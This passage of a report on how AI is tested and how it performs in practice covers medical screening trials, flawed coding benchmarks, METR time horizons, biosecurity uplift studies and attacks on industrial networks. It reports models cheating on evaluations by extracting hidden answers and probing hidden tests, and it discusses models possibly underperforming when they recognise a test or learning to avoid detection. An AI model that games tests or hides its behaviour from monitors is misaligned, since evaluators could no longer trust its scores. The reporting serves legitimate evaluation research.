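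There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 participants with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't show that AI-supported reading was better on this measure. It did meet its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, which is important because many scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

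The significance of the extra cancers detected is less certain. For every 1,000 participants, screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next appointment. Without it, the other 1.2 would have been found at a later screening, years afterwards, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called *overdiagnosis*, and it exposes a woman to treatment she doesn't need.

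*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening aims to catch such cancers early, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. *Sensitivity* was also higher with AI in MASAI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), but overdiagnosis would raise this figure too, because it is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Finding fewer cancers in the AI group in later screening rounds would be good evidence that the software brought diagnoses forward. None of the three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

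A better model won't necessarily reduce interval cancers. In the retrospective comparison, a newer version of the program used in MASAI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions, so the newer version had improved mainly on the cancers that radiologists were already finding.

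### When the software is wrong or switched off

AI support has also helped in colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which software that marked suspicious areas on the screen raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The additional adenomas were mostly small, and the trial didn't follow patients to see who developed cancer.

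A study at four Polish centres suggests that doctors who get used to this help may perform worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using it routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% among the same 19 experienced doctors. They may have come to rely on the software. However, the study wasn't randomised, and differences in patients, season or workload between the two periods could also explain the fall. The study is a reason to test doctors' unassisted skills, but it doesn't establish that AI eroded them or that any loss is permanent.

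Even if the loss is real, patients wouldn't necessarily be worse off overall. Suppose one hospital's detection rate rose 14 percentage points in colonoscopies with AI and fell 6 points in those without it. Its overall rate would still rise unless it performed about 70% or more of its colonoscopies without AI. The patients worse off would be those examined when the software was unavailable. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals.

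Wrong advice can also make skilled radiologists less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ratings were all correct, to build trust. When a later rating was wrong, the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The effect in a real clinic is probably much smaller, because the experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong and no patient was waiting for the result. In another experiment, doctors did about as badly when the same wrong advice was attributed to a human expert instead of an AI. People seem to defer to confident advice whatever its source, but one faulty program can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

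Hundreds of hospitals installed a sepsis alarm from the American health software company Epic before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that the alarm had done well in internal validation. When independent researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. These results are strong evidence that the software performed badly, but they don't show how many patients were harmed. A doctor might have recognised sepsis without the alarm, or been slower to suspect it because the alarm was silent.

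Evidence from individual injuries is even weaker. A surgical navigation system was allegedly linked to a patient's stroke, and a mushroom poisoning followed advice from an AI-generated guide. These cases suggest ways AI could hurt people, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Why screening software showed gains sooner

The screening software only ranked images by risk and marked anything suspicious. Sánchez suggests that this made its advice quick to check, because a radiologist can look at the marked area. Checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, but it fits the results. It would explain why GPT-4's better answers helped the doctors in Goh's trial so little, since they may have had no quick way to tell when the model was right and they were wrong.

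The software was also a fixed part of the process, since every mammogram went through it and its score determined how many people read the scan. A conversational assistant depends on someone deciding to ask, describing the problem well and acting on the reply. Penda's experience supports this explanation. Clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in less than half of consultations, whereas the second version checked the notes at set points in the visit, whether or not anyone asked.

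Epic's alarm had a narrow task and a fixed place, so those two things aren't enough. MASAI also had a clearly defined outcome and a trial large enough to measure it. Screening programmes examine large numbers of people in the same way and can check later who developed cancer. Primary care covers everything from rashes to heart defects, so no single outcome captures all of it. Mateen wanted 139,000 patients for his trial, which would have made it somewhat larger than MASAI.

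The results for the two kinds of AI are more similar than the headlines suggest. The clear gains in MASAI were in detection and workload, and those from the Kenyan tool were in diagnoses and treatment plans. In both trials, the adjusted results for the outcomes closest to patients' health, interval cancers and treatment failures, favoured AI but could have been due to chance.

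## Why test scores and results in use differ

GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases, but it did little to help the doctors who could consult it, and the trial couldn't show why. Software development offers better evidence on why scores and results differ, because researchers can rerun a model's code, show it to the people who would have to use it, and change one condition at a time. They have found several causes, most of which make a score look better than the results that follow, though some make it look worse.

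### Leaked answers and faulty tests

For about eighteen months, SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether a model could repair software. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and a program then runs hidden tests on the model's fix.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this version of the test, which it had created. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the descriptions had left out.

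OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole set. But 82 flawed problems out of 500 is already 16%, well above the 5–10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, compared with the 80.9% that the best models had reached.

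Models had seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to release notes that name the parameter the hidden test required.

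The audit shows that leaks and faulty tests interact, since a model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test that rejects another model's correct work. It doesn't show how many points the leaks added.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

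If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them. Some tests accept incomplete work, and the engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also cheated. The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test, it says, after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

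These faults matter most when people compare the leading models. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a fixed test becomes less useful as models improve, because soon only the hardest questions still distinguish between them. OpenAI audited the hardest questions in SWE-bench Verified, and most of them were faulty.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even a sound automatic test checks only what its designers could automate. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, compared automatic scores with the decisions of maintainers, the people who choose what goes into a software project (METR, 2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models for SWE-bench Verified problems, without knowing whether a human or a model had written each one. Most of the fixes had passed the automatic tests.

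The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic grader. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. Some were badly written, while others broke different parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

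The study tested first drafts, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the code after comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from a trial with experienced developers. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions that METR reviewed was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four that had passed. The original developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task, so the model's code could still have saved time.

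The right standard depends on what the code is for. An attacker needs a program that works once and doesn't care about its documentation, so the maintainers' verdict could understate what an attacker can do with a model. For software that controls a pump, even the maintainers' standard may be too low. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research in which nearly 40% of the solutions from code generators contained security weaknesses, even though the generators scored high on tests of whether code works.

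### Clean tasks and messy ones

Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, which suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it.

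Even the messier tasks leave out a lot of ordinary work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work, including that a program can score every task and that no task involves dealing with another agent.

Real workers also know their workplace. When METR gave outside contractors some problems from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, but lower than the staff's times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours, so a job that an employee finishes in 20 minutes could be too hard for the model.

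The kind of work can make an even larger difference. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. A horizon of several hours on programming tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would handle physical work.

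### One model, two scores on the same day

During a test, a model runs inside software that developers call a *harness* or *scaffold*. The harness passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

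The foundation uses the lower figure to compare companies because the standard harness gives none of them an advantage. The higher figure is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. A water company that connects the model to older software might get worse results than in either test.

### When a model cheats

Some models try to pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests.

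METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the horizon above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

METR doesn't consider any of these results robust. Treating every attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some tasks honestly. Treating them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

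Someone deciding whether to let a model run equipment may learn more from its cheating on tests than from its time horizon, because a model that gets around a test's restrictions might also get around a safety limit. The cheating rate is hard to apply to other settings, though, since METR believes it depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by timing people who complete it. It then runs the model on the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. If p is the chance of success, t the task's length and h the 50% time horizon, the curve is

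ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, the slope β shows how quickly the odds improve as tasks get shorter. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Odds of 80% are 4 to 1, and ln(4) is about 1.39. The step from 27 to 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings, so

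β = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.4.

With this slope, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The model's chance of success would rise from 50% on a 289-minute task to 60% on a task of about 145 minutes and 69% on one of about 72 minutes.

On the same curve, 99% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and ln(99) is about 4.6. Dividing this by the unrounded slope gives 11.3 halvings, which reduces 289 minutes to about 7 seconds.

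Nobody has measured that 7-second horizon. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, while the original study had about 170 tasks in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's measured horizon would be zero.

The 7-second result is also very sensitive to the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The same calculation would give about 12 seconds if that horizon were 32 minutes, and about 3 seconds if it were 22. METR takes the 80% horizon from the same curve as the 50% horizon. Success on very long tasks can flatten that curve and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model is no worse at short tasks. METR attributed the wide gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to its relative success on longer tasks, so the 7-second result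 may partly reflect a strength.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. The 27-minute horizon falls within this flat range, where a small error in the success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. Extrapolating METR's straight line from there to 7 seconds crosses most of the range.

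*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. With a half-life of 289 minutes, this model would put the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, more than 30 times as long as the logistic curve does. But it would also put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, far above METR's 27, so it isn't a reliable replacement for the logistic curve.

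Even the 50% horizon is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The method is much better at showing that models have improved by a large factor over several years than at showing which of two recent models is ahead.

### Ten steps at 95% each

Long tasks are difficult even for a model that seldom makes mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

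Checking each step and retrying it once can greatly change this. The table assumes that a retry also works 95% of the time, except in the last row.

| Check after each step | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Catches every error | 99.75% | 98% |
| Catches half of the errors | 97.4% | 77% |
| Catches half of the errors and rejects 10% of correct steps | 96.9% | 73% |
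| Catches every error, but only one retry in five works | 96% | 66% |

The last row is realistic when a model fails because it lacks some knowledge or skill. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the rest, so trying again would help with only a minority of the tasks.

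Checks can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that asking a model to reconsider can make it abandon a correct answer. It also describes experiments in which early mistakes made later ones more likely in models that didn't reason at length before replying. Because these errors weren't independent, multiplying single-step success rates together would overstate the chance of finishing a task with many steps. The reasoning version of Qwen3, however, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth turn.

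METR's time horizons already account for mistakes that an agent notices and corrects during a run, so adding the benefit of those corrections would count it twice. Retrying also helps only if the first attempt does no damage. An agent can rewrite a program that crashes, but a second attempt does little good if the first one opened the wrong valve and flooded a building.

### Tests based on paid work

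Two tests from late 2025 were designed to resemble real jobs more closely, and their results were very different. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same field compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

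In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI points out that the experts write the tasks privately, so leaked answers are probably less of a problem here than in SWE-bench.

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They collected 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animated videos and computer games. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average and cost about $630. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and in early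 2026 the highest published score was still below 5%. Those scores predate GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do much better.

Both tests compare AI with a professional's finished work, so the grading probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Task length explains some of it. If a 29-hour project were a chain of four GDPval tasks, a model that succeeded at 47.6% of GDPval tasks would complete all four about 5% of the time, not far from the first results of the Remote Labor Index. But the same calculation gives 25% for GPT-5.2, which succeeded at 70.9% of GDPval tasks, and scores on the index stayed below 5%.

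The kind of work must therefore matter too. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce easily. Many freelance projects require drawings, sound or video, and a model may be unable to see or hear the flaws in its own work. A project may also need several files that fit together, and one missing or corrupted file can make the rest unacceptable.

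A GDPval win rate is not the share of jobs that AI could do. In GDPval, the model gets a full description of the task and the files it needs, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. The win rate also counts all losses equally, so a slightly inferior slide show lowers it as much as a catastrophic failure does. OpenAI's graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category that includes suggesting actions that would physically hurt someone.

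### When tests understate ability

Researchers call it *under-elicitation* when a test fails to bring out what a model can do. A tester may give the model poor tools, write unclear instructions or stop it before it has finished. If the ARC Prize Foundation had used only its standard harness, readers could not have known that the same model could score 99.9%.

METR tries to limit this problem by choosing and adjusting a harness on a small set of practice tasks, then checking whether the model ran out of its *token budget*, the amount of text it may process. But an evaluation usually takes METR one or two weeks, and an attacker who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can spend months improving the prompts and tools. So a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is less reassuring than it looks. The same low score would be more useful to a company choosing a product, if the company planned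 to use the model much as the testers had.

A model may also do worse if it recognises a test and expects a high score to lead to restrictions, as in the experiments Bengio and colleagues describe. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning a lot about the evaluation environment. That doesn't establish that the model held back, and its cheating suggests it was often trying to score well.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection. A test before release can't distinguish such a model from one that really is better behaved. METR says telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

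## Biological weapons: test scores and a laboratory trial

Under-elicitation matters most for abilities that developers hope a model lacks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Researchers study this risk through tests of what models know and a few trials of what people can do with a model's help, because there is no public record of an AI-assisted biological attack injuring anyone.

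### From an answer on a screen to a physical result

A model's knowledge alone is a poor measure of this danger, because even a model that answers every question correctly provides no uplift if all its users fail at a later step. Uplift, which is how much a model improves people's chance of success, is a better measure. A trial can express it as a ratio by dividing the share of people who succeed with a model and the internet by the share who succeed with the internet alone. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference.

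They could fail at several later steps. They need materials and equipment, which a chatbot can't supply, and enough manual skill to use them. When an experiment goes wrong, they have to work out why and fix it. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that nobody can learn to do this from a textbook alone. All this takes time, during which they may give up or attract attention.

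Scientists call skills that are hard to write down *tacit knowledge*. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak rank these skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that learning simple manual techniques takes days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak barrier to misuse, because the simplest forms require only basic skills. Their estimates come from their experience at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, so a trial with novices is better evidence.

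### Scores on the virology test

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts, who each answered a portion of the questions, averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialties.

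Novices who took the test with a model's help averaged 28% in a study by the company Scale AI. That is better than the experts, but only about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some of the difference may be because the novices used older models. The doctors who consulted GPT-4 also did worse than the model by itself. Still, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that across eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

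The virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. The report's evaluation also left out 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test because they required images, although people working in a laboratory depend heavily on what they can see.

Earlier studies had found less uplift, even in written work. In January 2024 RAND reported that when small teams planned a hypothetical attack, their plans were not significantly more workable with a language model than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI published a test with 50 biologists and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but either difference could be due to chance. Both studies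 used much weaker models and judged only written work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

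The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The researchers assessed the results without knowing which group they came from. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that together resemble the construction of a virus, although the virus in the trial was harmless and can't replicate by itself. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task.

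| Task | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four of the 77 people in the AI group finished, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. People who succeeded at one core task also tended to succeed at the others. If success at each task had been unrelated, only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The design partly explains this, because nobody could attempt the virus task before growing the cells.

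The AI group did progress faster, finishing the cell task about six days earlier on average and leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads aren't independent evidence, since a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next.

### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Almost everyone failed, which made the trial much less able to detect any effect of AI.

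Suppose the true success rates were 6.6% without AI and 20% with it. With 76 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.066 × 0.934 / 76 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 76) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. To pass a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the measured difference would have to be about 9 points. The true difference of 13.4 points is 0.8 standard errors above that threshold, which gives the trial about a 79% chance of detecting it. So for the conventional 80% chance, AI would have to roughly triple the success rate. A two-sided test, which also looks for harm from AI, would require a rate of about 22%.

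Hong and colleagues' calculation gives a similar answer. They estimate a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17.5%). By the same approximation as above, a trial would need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled success rate, and about 1,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a rate 1.4 times as high.

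The AI group did slightly worse, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. A tripling of the success rate with AI is therefore unlikely, but the data are compatible with a doubling or a halving.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish it.

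### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which text can't easily convey. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer another explanation. Their team from SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on how they chose materials and a method for the DNA task, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

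But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice, which novices would have had difficulty noticing. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a workable combination of materials and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The 29 may have been more careful than the others, so 41% could overstate how many of the rest would have succeeded with a correct plan.

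Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a newer model, though measuring it would require another trial. As far as public records show, nobody had published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by December 2026.

The delay is partly practical. According to METR's account, written by a co-author of the trial, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still working. The account recommends a new trial every six months. Developers can produce new tests faster than that. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to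 troubleshooting than exam questions are, but they don't measure what a person can do at a bench.

Repeating the trial with novices would also leave out trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more from a model, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. They also start with more skill, so even a small relative increase in their success rate could matter more than a large one for people who almost always fail.

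### What experts expected

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants hadn't expected models to match such a team before 2030, but the institute then found that o3 had done so by April 2025.

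A later survey by the institute suggests that people did not conclude from the score alone that the risk had risen fivefold. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 experts and forecasters gave a median risk of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, although o3 had already matched the virologists. The respondents were a different group and answered mostly different questions, so the comparison with the earlier survey is rough. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median is a poor basis for precise calculation.

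The same people predicted the trial's results, with a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

After seeing the results, 65 people answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They expected only 7% of a group using 2026 AI models to succeed, but they forecast this before Rodriguez and colleagues published evidence that bad advice had held the trial's participants back.

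### The developers' thresholds

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and CB-2 for significant help with novel ones. In June 2026 it treated its strongest models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI treats its leading models as "High" in biology, meaning they might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

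Critics object that such judgements rest mostly on tests and written exercises. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research and found it immature, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. Hong and colleagues have since addressed some of the complaint about methods, but their result also supports the critics. The models in their trial made no clear difference to whether novices could finish the work, even though they included o3, which had outscored most virologists on a written test.

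The companies' position is easier to defend as a precaution than as a finding that their models are dangerous. When models knew less than experts, a low score was fairly good evidence that they couldn't help much. A high score no longer gives that reassurance, but it doesn't show that a novice would succeed. According to METR, effective safeguards take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show a large uplift won't have them ready. METR also acknowledges that safeguards block some legitimate scientific questions.

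Waiting for a recorded attack would be even slower, and possibly very harmful. Even if the yearly risk of a major epidemic had risen from 0.3% to 1.5%, there would be a 93% chance of having none in five years. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the British government is already putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, with up to £200 million more in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

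## Computer intrusions and physical equipment

Researchers have real AI-assisted computer intrusions to study, which they don't have for biological weapons. In 2026, attackers caused flooding at American water utilities and fires in French shops, but by early December no investigator had publicly shown that AI helped cause the damage. The French case comes closest, because researchers have found the suspected group running AI tools, though they haven't tied those tools to the attack.

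### The boundary between the office and the plant

A water company usually has an office network, which carries email, bills and customer records, and an operational technology network, which controls pumps and valves. Engineers put firewalls between the two and limit which machines can communicate across the boundary, so that someone who breaks into an employee's email can't start a pump.

An intruder in the office network still has to find a way into the network that controls the equipment. They then need to know which change would do damage, because a controller that accepts their command might run either a chlorine pump or an ornamental fountain. Relief valves, automatic shutdowns and staff who can switch to manual control may still prevent an accident. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, a Japanese report, Dragos chief executive Robert Lee said that until about 2021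 infrastructure varied so much between countries and industries that anyone who wanted to destroy equipment had to design each attack separately. A substation in Washington, for instance, had different equipment from one in Tokyo.

Reaching a company's control network doesn't guarantee control of its equipment either. In February 2020, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files) spread from an American gas company's office network to its control network and locked the screens that operators watch. It didn't affect the controllers, and the company kept control of its equipment, according to nathanhammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter that draws on official records.

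Some equipment has no such boundary, because its owner has connected it to the internet so that technicians can adjust it remotely. An attacker who finds it can reach it without going through the office network. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which 44% of respondents named devices like these as an initial route for attackers, up from 33% a year earlier.

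### What the laboratory tests measured

The Booz Allen test included the crossing. Models met all eight objectives and moved a robotic arm. The laboratory imitated a manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including some real controllers. According to Help Net Security, the models received the network's boundaries but no engineering documents or advice about industrial equipment. They therefore supplied much of the specialist knowledge that an intruder would otherwise need. Firewalls and other defences slowed them, and one controller at first rejected a stop command, but the models often found another way.

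Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the environment, and that other researchers would need to repeat the test to show how broadly the results apply. People had to approve every exploit as well as the physical actions. Approval adds delay, so an unsupervised model might have worked faster, but it might also have made mistakes that the supervisors prevented.

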